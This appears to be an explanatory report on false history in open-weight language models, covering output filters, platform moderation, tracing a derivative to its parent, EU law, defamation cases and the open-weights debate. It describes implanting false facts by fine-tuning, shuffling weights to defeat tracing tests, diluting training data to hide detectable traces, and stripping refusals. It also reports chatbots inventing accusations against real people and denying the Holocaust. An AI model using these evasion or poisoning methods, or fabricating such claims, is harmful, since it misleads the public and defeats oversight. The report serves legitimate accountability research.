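3. If the question is safe, the chatbot writes an answer.
4. Llama Guard checks the answer in the same way, and the software blocks it if it is unsafe.

The first version had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. None of them covers a wrong date or a softened account of a famine. Llama Guard 3, released in July 2024, has 14 categories, and three of these touch on false statements about the past:

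| Category | What it covers | A historical misstatement it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | False statements likely to harm a living person's reputation | A false accusation against someone who died in 1950 |
| Hate | Text that demeans people because of traits such as race or religion | A politely worded denial of a genocide |
| Elections | False information about how, when and where people vote | A false result for an election held decades ago |

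A deployer can add a new category, because Llama Guard takes its list of categories as part of its input. But a category called "false claims about history" would be only as reliable as Llama Guard's knowledge of history. Meta warns that some existing categories, including defamation and elections, require up-to-date facts that the filter may not have. A filter fine-tuned from Llama 2 might well accept 1 October as Taiwan's national day, for the same reasons that a chatbot fine-tuned from it might give that answer.

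A fixed list of well-known falsehoods is more realistic. A museum could give the filter the standard claims of Holocaust deniers and have it flag any answer that asserts one. As with data filtering, rebuttals that quote the claims would be hard to distinguish from answers that assert them.

Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their list of safeguards suited to open weights because the deployer decides whether to run them. According to the model card that Unsloth reproduces, Meta's tests for common uses of Muse Glimmer examined systems that combined the model with filters on questions and answers. Someone who downloads the model and runs it alone has a less protected system than the one in those tests.

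### Hugging Face as a point of control

Most people find open-weight models through a few websites, so a platform can make a derivative much harder to find. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits defamatory content and intentionally deceptive content, such as disinformation. The company can disable a model's page, require users to request access, or add a warning label.

Two removals show what prompts Hugging Face to act. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on several years of posts from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but by then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Kilcher reported that it scored higher than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, so accuracy was not the reason for the removal. Hugging Face also took down PoisonGPT, but its imitation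 of EleutherAI's account name would have been grounds for removal regardless of the model's output.

Both models attracted a good deal of publicity, but a derivative that played down a massacre in one answer out of a thousand would not. Checking for such derivatives would mean questioning almost two million models about thousands of events and having people who know the history review the answers. Hugging Face also allows many models that other companies would not host, including thousands that their makers have modified to stop them refusing requests.

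The platform also helps people alter models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), published on the day of the model's release, includes example code for fine-tuning it. LoRA training needs one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and full fine-tuning needs eight of them. Most people use such tools for ordinary work, and Hugging Face can't tell from the code what examples a person will train on.

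The chipmaker Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the main distributor of AI models. Nvidia profits when AI models are widely used, and the purchase gives it a say in what the platform removes. It has promised to keep the platform open, so stricter moderation seems unlikely.

Removing a derivative from one platform does not keep it off the others. Meta offers the weights of Muse Spark Open on four sites, run by Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft, and seven companies served the model to users on the day of its release. A developer whose derivative breaks one site's rules can try another site or share the files directly.

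### The withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

A case at Google in November 2025 shows that withdrawing a model from a platform may change little. People could also try Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, in AI Studio, a website where developers experiment with Google's models.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to complain about an answer from Gemma. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign, with links to news articles. According to Blackburn, there had never been such an accusation, the campaign took place in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories.

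Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, explaining that non-developers had been using it as a consumer tool for factual questions, which it was never intended to be. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, and the weights remained available for download.

The withdrawal probably reduced the number of people who would receive such an answer by accident, because few casual users install a model themselves. But it did not change the model, so anyone who had downloaded the same version could still ask the same question, and derivatives of that version may have kept the tendency to invent an answer.

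The complaint came from a senator and concerned a living person who knew the answer was false. An invented accusation against a minor official of the 1920s would be just as wrong, but it might go unnoticed.

### Tracing a derivative to its parent

Many developers declare the parent of their model, and Hugging Face displays the resulting family tree. Others omit this information or conceal the parent. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several stages of modification in different countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm. Researchers have therefore developed ways to establish a model's ancestry from the model itself.

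#### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer can hide a mark in the weights before release. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a secret table of numbers X and a secret string of bits b. During training, they added a second loss that pushed the weights w of one layer to satisfy

$$\sigma(X_j \cdot w) \approx b_j$$

for every bit j, where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. To check a suspect model, the developer multiplies its weights by X and reads off the bits. An unrelated model matches each bit with a probability of about one half, so it matches a 20-bit string by chance about once in a million times. In tests on image classifiers, the mark survived fine-tuning and the removal of 65% of the weights. Those tests used far smaller networks than today's language models, and someone who suspects a mark can try to overwrite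 it.

A developer cannot check for a mark in the weights if the suspect model runs on someone else's computer. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase. The developer sends the phrase to a suspect chatbot and checks for the fixed reply. The fingerprint persisted through fine-tuning in tests on 11 models.

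In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to mark the text itself by training models to favour certain words in a pattern that a program can detect. Further fine-tuning on ordinary text weakened the pattern, so it would be an unreliable way to identify a derivative's text.

A model's training can leave traces that identify copies of it, even when its developers did not plan this. Such traces settled a dispute in June 2024, when users accused a group at Stanford University of copying Llama3-V from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model that can read images. The Chinese developers had trained their model to recognise writing on bamboo slips from about 300 BC, using scans they had labelled themselves and never published. Llama3-V could read the same characters and made the same mistakes. Two of the Stanford students apologised, and the group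 withdrew Llama3-V.

#### Family trees from weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstructed family trees without any help from the developers. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, so a derivative's weights lie much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. If the maker used LoRA and merged the result, subtracting the parent's matrix from the derivative's leaves

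$$(W + BA) - W = BA$$

whose rank is at most r, often 8 or 16. The difference between two unrelated matrices of 4,096 rows and columns would almost always have a rank of 4,096.

Distance shows that two models are related, but not which one came first. To infer the order, the method counts extreme values among the weights, which tend to become more common during pretraining and less common during fine-tuning. The model with fewer extreme values is therefore more likely to be the derivative. A standard algorithm then finds the tree that fits the inferred order with the smallest total distance. The method recovered trees for models from the Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion families.

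#### A test of independence, worked through

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models began from separate random weights. It gives a way to judge whether the distance between them is small enough to indicate a shared origin.

The test relies on the hidden units in a model's layers, each of which has its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. Training starts from random values and treats all units alike, so two models trained separately have no reason to place similar units in the same position, but a fine-tuned model keeps the order of the model it started from.

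In a simple example, models A and B each have only four units in one layer. The tester calculates the cosine similarity between units in matching positions and gets 0.97, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.96, for a total of 3.86. The tester then repeats the calculation with B's units in every other possible order. Each of these orders replaces at least two of the values with numbers near zero, so the total falls to about 2 or less. If the models were independent, each of the 24 possible orders would be equally likely to give the highest total, so the chance that the original order does so would be 1 in 24, or about 4%.

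Real layers have thousands of units, too many to try every order. The tester draws T random orders and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random orders with a total at least as high}}{1 + T}$$

When none of 999 random orders reaches the original total, p is 1/1,000. An independent pair would produce a value that low about once in a thousand tests.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models to see whether the two models in each pair had been trained independently. They correctly identified every related pair, including those in which one or both models had been fine-tuned. The p-values are valid regardless of the training data, so two chatbots trained separately on the same propaganda would still pass as independent, even though they would give similar answers about history.

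Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units, which leaves its answers unchanged but defeats the test. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this case. In most current language models, two matrices feed the same hidden units, and a shuffle must reorder both the same way or the model stops working. The tester matches the units of A and B using one matrix, then again using the other. If the models are related, the two matchings agree. This test gives no exact p-value, but it identified related models reliably. It also showed which parts of Llama 3.1 8B were used by Meta to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

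A similarity score without such a test can leave a dispute unresolved. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and accused Huawei of copying. Huawei denied it. Whether 0.927 is evidence of copying depends on how high the correlation can be between unrelated models of similar design.

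None of these comparisons of weights can detect distillation. A test of independence would link DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models to Qwen but not to R1, although DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers.

### Signs of what a maker added

Knowing which model a derivative was built from doesn't reveal what its maker changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave signs of that subject in the model's activations, even when the model processes unrelated text.

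They ran the parent and the derivative on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h'_j(x_n) - h_j(x_n)\big)$$

Here h is the parent's activations, h′ is the derivative's, and N is the number of texts. The texts have no common subject, so differences that depend on a particular text mostly average out, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning added.

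The researchers interpreted the shift by converting it into the tokens most closely associated with it, and by adding a magnified version to the derivative's activations while it answered ordinary questions. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its shift corresponded to words such as "culinary", and when the researchers magnified it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about cake baking.

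To measure how informative these signs were, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each derivative had learned. GPT-5 could also ask both the derivative and its base model five questions. A second language model graded its conclusion against the truth on a scale from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 derivatives with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which contained implanted false facts.

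| What GPT-5 had to work with | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs from the activations, and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Signs from the activations, and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No signs, and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

For an implanted fact, GPT-5 had to identify only the general subject to earn a grade of 2. Concluding that someone had trained the model on cake baking was enough, even if GPT-5 didn't discover the false oven temperature. Knowing the subject would still greatly help someone looking for false history. If the signs pointed to the 2022 Kansas referendum, for example, a tester would know which answers to check.

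The method requires the weights of both models, but the comparison model doesn't have to be the exact parent. For five of the false facts in two models, the researchers used the base version for comparison instead of the chat version, and GPT-5 did about as well.

#### What weakens the signal

Minder and colleagues believe the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always making text about cakes slightly more likely. When they removed the shift from three derivatives, all three became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

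Adding unrelated text to the training data therefore weakens the signal. When the researchers mixed web pages with 40,000 documents about a false fact, just 4,000 pages weakened it substantially. With 40,000 pages, GPT-5's average grade was no longer above 2 for any model. The added pages also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, much more in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model than in the others.

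Slocum and colleagues used the same equal shares, partly to reduce unprompted mentions of the implanted fact. A maker who follows their recipe for that reason would probably also hide the signs unintentionally.

Broad fine-tuning is even harder to detect. Ordinary chat training produced few or no signs, and training on a whole professional field produced weaker signs than training on a single fact. The national day was at most a small part of the varied collection the Taiwanese chatbot learned from, so the method would probably have missed it.

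### What a trace can establish

Tracing could still have helped with the dispute over that chatbot's origins. If someone kept a copy of the weights, a test of independence would almost certainly link the chatbot to both Llama 2 and Atom-7B, since Atom-7B also came from Llama 2. The test alone could not show whether the team had used Atom-7B, but the distances between the three sets of weights might. If the chatbot's weights are closer to Atom-7B's than to the original Llama 2's, the team probably started from Atom-7B.

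That would identify the parent model but not the source of the false answers. To find that source, a researcher would still have to ask the parent the same Chinese questions.

A developer enforcing a licence could use this evidence to prove that a derivative came from its model, and a hosting platform could use it to fill in or correct the record of which models the derivative came from. The evidence doesn't identify who made the derivative or show whether they meant to deceive, and neither use would change the answers received by people already running it.

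## Who answers for a derivative's statements, and how much control is wanted

Tracing a derivative to its original model does not establish who is responsible for its answers. Five parties may be involved in a false statement: the original developer, the maker of the derivative, the host that stores the files, the deployer that runs the chatbot, and the user. European law gives most of them duties, but few of these concern whether a model's output is true. Defamation law and laws against Holocaust denial do, but the best-known cases involve companies that ran the chatbot themselves.

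### The five parties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots. If someone released the Taiwanese chatbot in the EU today, the main duties would fall roughly as follows:

| Party | In the Taiwanese case | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Meta | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. |
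| Maker of the derivative | The CKIP lab | The same duties for the part it changed, but only after a very large change. |
| Host | The site that stored the files | None as a model provider, because that role belongs to whoever uploads the model. |
| Deployer | The CKIP lab, which ran the test page | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and label certain published texts. |
| User | The people who asked it questions | None for private use. |

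A developer can meet all of these duties even if its model gives wrong dates. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess "systemic risks", which include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That rule might cover one of these models if it systematically spread a government's propaganda, but it would not cover a small chatbot that gave the wrong national day.

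The duties in the first row apply only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as one if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For most language models a developer can estimate the number as

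$$C \approx 6PD$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This gives about 8.4 × 10²³ for the largest Llama 2 model, but only 8.4 × 10²² for the 7-billion-parameter version, the parent of the Taiwanese chatbot. That version falls just below the line, although a smaller model can still count if it is unusually capable.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They don't cover liability law, so a maker with no duties under them could still lose a lawsuit.

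#### The open-source exemption

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. All developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

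Llama 2 would not qualify, because the Commission rejects licences that require a further agreement above a certain number of users. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek R1's MIT licence have no such condition. But the Commission accepts narrow restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. It is unclear whether a ban on disinformation would pass that test.

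The summary of training data is probably the most useful of these documents for makers who care about history. A Taiwanese team choosing a parent model could use it to check for large amounts of mainland web text. But developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2025, including Llama 2 and the original R1.

#### When a modifier becomes a provider

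The Commission did not want everyone who fine-tunes a model to take on the duties of a provider. Under its guidelines, the maker of a derivative becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working test is whether the change used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

One of the Commission's own examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens:

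$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{23}$$

A third of this is about 1.2 × 10²³. Suppose someone uses LoRA to implant a false historical event in this model, with as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for one fact. That means 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens and the same number of web pages. If the pages are about as long as the documents, the total is 40 million tokens:

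$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{7}) \approx 4.1 \times 10^{17}$$

The result is 300,000 times below the threshold for becoming a provider. The true figure for LoRA is even lower, because the program does not calculate updates for the parent model's own weights. Both estimates use the same number of parameters, so they differ only in the number of tokens, and this maker would need 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

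Much larger projects also stay below the threshold. For Llama 2, the threshold is about 670 billion tokens, and the Taiwan-LLM derivative added a little over 30 billion. A maker who can't determine or estimate how much computation the original model took uses a fixed threshold instead, which for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations. The LoRA example used about 1/80,000 of that.

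The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It chose a relative threshold to treat small and large models equally, and makers can estimate computation fairly easily. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's statements about the past have changed, since a handful of censored answers was enough to make a Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan.

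Even a derivative's maker who exceeded the threshold would mainly have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. For models with systemic risk, the Commission reasons in its guidelines that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This suggests that the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones, though the Commission does not say so.

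### What has applied since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall could end official distribution in the EU but would not delete the copies on people's computers.

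The AI Office used its powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent one set of requests for information about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

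Rules on transparency also took effect on 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that chatbots must tell users they are not human, and that the rules also cover AI-generated text on matters of public interest. An organisation that publishes such text must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers can learn from a label that a program wrote an account of a famine, but not that the account leaves out the deaths. When a company builds a chatbot on someone else's model, as most makers of derivatives do, national authorities rather than the AI Office generally enforce these rules.

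The EU bans some AI systems for what they produce. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Act has no comparable ban for false history, which would be much harder to define than such images.

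### Defamation

In the United States, a person suing for defamation must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to others, and was at least negligent. A public figure must instead show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in a Delaware court in April 2025. According to his lawyers' announcement, Dhillon Law Group's *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), the company's chatbot, Meta AI, repeatedly stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and was arrested for a misdemeanour. Starbuck was at home in Tennessee that day. He sued over a factual error about a recent historical event, which he had a personal reason to notice.

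Meta settled within months. Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* reports that Starbuck became an adviser to the company on preventing bias in its AI. His work also covers the risk of invented information, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Meta was liable for the chatbot's answers.

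A Georgia court did decide another case, in which radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong and did not believe the claim. Warnings may protect a deployer less if people use its derivative as a reference work.

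Starbuck's lawyers stressed that Meta AI kept making the statements. A company that runs a chatbot can act on a complaint, and failing to do so may count against it in court. A developer that has only published weights can't act on complaints about downloaded copies, as the Gemma case showed.

Defamation law also covers very few false statements about history. Under American and English law, relatives generally cannot sue for defamation of a dead person, and a false account of a treaty or a famine may not mention any living person.

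### Holocaust denial and the French inquiry into Grok

Holocaust denial laws don't require a living claimant. Since 1990, France has made it a crime to publicly contest the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal judged. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public denial or gross trivialisation of genocide, at least when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. A bland museum label that leaves out the worst facts probably wouldn't be punishable under that standard.

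French prosecutors are investigating answers from Grok, the chatbot that xAI built and offers through Elon Musk's social network X. In a widely shared French post, Grok repeated a standard Holocaust-denial claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection against typhus. NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content* reports that Grok later called this answer wrong and cited evidence that Zyklon B gas had killed more than a million people there.

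The Paris investigation began in January 2025 with a complaint about X's algorithms, and prosecutors later widened it to include Grok's alleged Holocaust denial and its sexual deepfakes. Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend voluntary interviews in April 2026. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor's office announced on 7 May that investigating judges had taken over. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which would not be a finding of guilt.

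One alleged offence is complicity in denying crimes against humanity. A court would have to decide what a chatbot's operators must have known or intended when it produces a denial that none of them wrote. Grok is a relatively simple case, since related companies developed the model, ran it and published its answers. Even in this case, the US Justice Department has reportedly declined to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*.

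### Open questions about downloaded models

There seems to be no reported judgment on who is liable when a downloaded derivative defames someone or denies the Holocaust. If a French website runs a chatbot on an anonymous derivative of an American model, and the chatbot publicly denies the Holocaust, the website's operator is the most obvious defendant, because it made the statement public and could have tested the model.

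The maker of the derivative would be at greater legal risk if prosecutors could show that the maker had trained it on denialist texts to produce such answers. A maker whose ordinary fine-tuning had weakened the parent model's refusals would have a much better defence. The original developer is less directly involved, since it neither wrote the answer nor chose the new training data.

The host's liability is also uncertain. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects a host from liability for users' material unless the host knows the material is illegal and fails to act. But a file of weights contains no readable denial, and the model may produce one only in reply to certain questions, so it is unclear whether the file itself is illegal content.

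Users can also be sued. Someone who publishes a chatbot's false statement under their own name is usually responsible for it, as they would be for a rumour. The French article *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu* reports that xAI has sued a user, accusing them of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. It interprets the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the supplier of a neutral tool. A developer of open weights could make that argument more easily than xAI, because the developer doesn't run the tool.

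It can also be hard to find the deployer. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) describes a 293-day study of publicly reachable computers running open models, many derived from Llama and Gemma. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. About 30% of the computers were in China and 20% in the United States, so a court in one country could reach only some of them.

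### California's vetoed bill and other state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made original developers partly responsible for derivatives. Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" from those models or their derivatives. Someone who fine-tuned a copy would have become its developer, in place of the original developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

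The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the final version limited this to copies they controlled. It defined critical harms as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. It excluded harms from information an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere. The bill would almost never have applied to false statements about history. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

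California's replacement, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't carry over the duty to prevent harm from other people's derivatives. Under another California law of 2025, Assembly Bill 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't use the defence that the system acted autonomously, but they can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

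Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, defined modification by its effect instead of the computation it used. A person who deliberately changed a system became its developer if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A similar test for historical claims could have covered the Taiwanese chatbot, whose false answers required little computation. But someone would have to decide which changes to an account of the past create a risk, and many hobbyists could not afford legal advice on that question.

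### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

Governments have also considered restricting the weights themselves. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised against this for the models then available. It recommended that the government gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The agency looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology.

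The dispute returned in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against such models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the organisations that signed a letter defending open weights; PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counts 77 signatories. Willison (2026) quotes a passage that appeals to "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies".

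Axios's *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that they help competition and give customers more control, but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

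Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Less capable models would be exempt, presumably including the small models behind many derivatives. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale. His reply does not mention false information about the past.

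Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells the processors on which many open models run. According to Bergen and Mackenzie's *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*, Anthropic sells access to closed models and faces growing competition from open ones ahead of its expected stock-market listing. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

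### The case for restriction, applied to false history

Amodei's point that released weights "cannot be withdrawn" applies to any fault in a model, including a false account of a massacre, but the consequences differ. A person who uses a model to build a biological weapon needs to succeed only once, and nobody can undo the deaths. A false account does most of its harm when many people come to believe it, so others have time to rebut it.

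False history can still do serious harm. Denying atrocities hurts survivors and their families, and governments have used invented grievances to prepare the public for war. A person who learns history from a single chatbot may never see a correction. These harms justify some control, but they are a weaker reason to stop a release than the risk of a pandemic.

Restriction has also gained support because open models are catching up. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers link China's use of open weights to a shrinking gap between Chinese and American AI. Greater capability matters a lot for hacking, since a stronger model can break into systems that an older one could not, but less for false history, since Mistral's small 2024 model already wrote revisionist accounts on request. Better models could make forged documents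 and personal persuasion more convincing, but withholding the next release would not stop people from doing what existing models already allow.

The ease of removing safeguards is a strong argument where a refusal is the main obstacle to harm. An AI security executive says in WXXI News that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now remove them. But refusals were never much of an obstacle to most revisionist history, even in the closed models that Ortu and colleagues tested. By NTIA's standard, open weights therefore add little to a propagandist's ability to produce text.

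Open weights may help propagandists distribute their material. For example, someone can build a slanted derivative into a homework app, where pupils ask sincere questions and have no reason to suspect the answers. The developer of a closed model could detect such a service and cut it off. This seems the best historical argument for restricting open weights, although an app that gives a closed model hidden instructions could do much the same until the developer noticed.

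### The case for openness, applied to false history

Independent research depends heavily on access to weights. Without it, Naseh and colleagues could not have shown that the censorship was in R1 itself, and nobody could compare a derivative's internal activity with its parent's. Access to weights also helps people who want to add a slant, but they need much less access, since a set of training documents is enough.

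Open weights also let people add languages and histories that the original developer neglected. Models handle Guinea's history poorly, for example, and a university there could fine-tune an open model on its own archives without waiting for an American company to find the project worthwhile. The university would need to choose its data carefully, as the Taiwanese lab's mistake shows.

Anyone free to alter a model is also free to correct it. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission to train the censorship out of R1, though the result had some errors. A rule requiring every derivative to keep the original model's account of history would also protect DeepSeek's account of Taiwan. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese weights. Such a ban would have prevented Perplexity's project had it been in place earlier.

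Central control also gives governments and litigants a single place to apply pressure. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can help prevent top-down government interference with access to information. China's 2023 rules, for example, require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, Starbuck gained an advisory role on political bias at Meta through a private lawsuit. It is not known how much his advice has changed Meta AI's answers, but any change would reach all of its many users at once.

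Having many derivatives does not guarantee many points of view, which weakens this argument. People who fine-tune Qwen for customer service may all pass on its state-aligned framing without noticing. Open weights allow someone to correct a model but do not ensure that anyone will, or that users will choose the corrected version.

### Where control would do the most good

The case for controlling what a model says about history is strongest when someone offers the model to the public. A company that sells a history tutor to schools chooses the model and knows the syllabus. It can have historians check the answers, and it can correct or withdraw the model. Courts also usually have jurisdiction over it. The original developer has none of these advantages once the weights are on other people's computers.

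Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that laboratories are not responsible for every misuse but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks and provide tools to reduce them. For statements about history, that could mean publishing error rates by country and language before release, so that someone fine-tuning the model in Guinea knows what to check. When asked about its own responsibilities, Meta declined to answer and pointed to its protection tools and its guide to responsible use.

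According to Israel National News' *Open-source AI models easily manipulated to generate antisemitic content*, the ADL wants governments to require disclaimers on AI-generated content about sensitive topics and safety audits that involve civil society experts. Audits could uncover faults that a company's own staff miss. But if a government could block a model for failing an audit of what it says about history, it would gain power over which accounts of the past people may publish. A requirement to publish the results would carry less of that risk.

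A short statement of a derivative's parent model and training data would take its maker little effort. In the Taiwan case, such a statement might have settled within a day whether the chatbot had used Atom-7B and which dialogue data the lab had converted. The Commission's threshold exempts almost all makers from providing one, and an anonymous propagandist would ignore the requirement anyway. These statements would mainly help honest makers and the people who build on their work.
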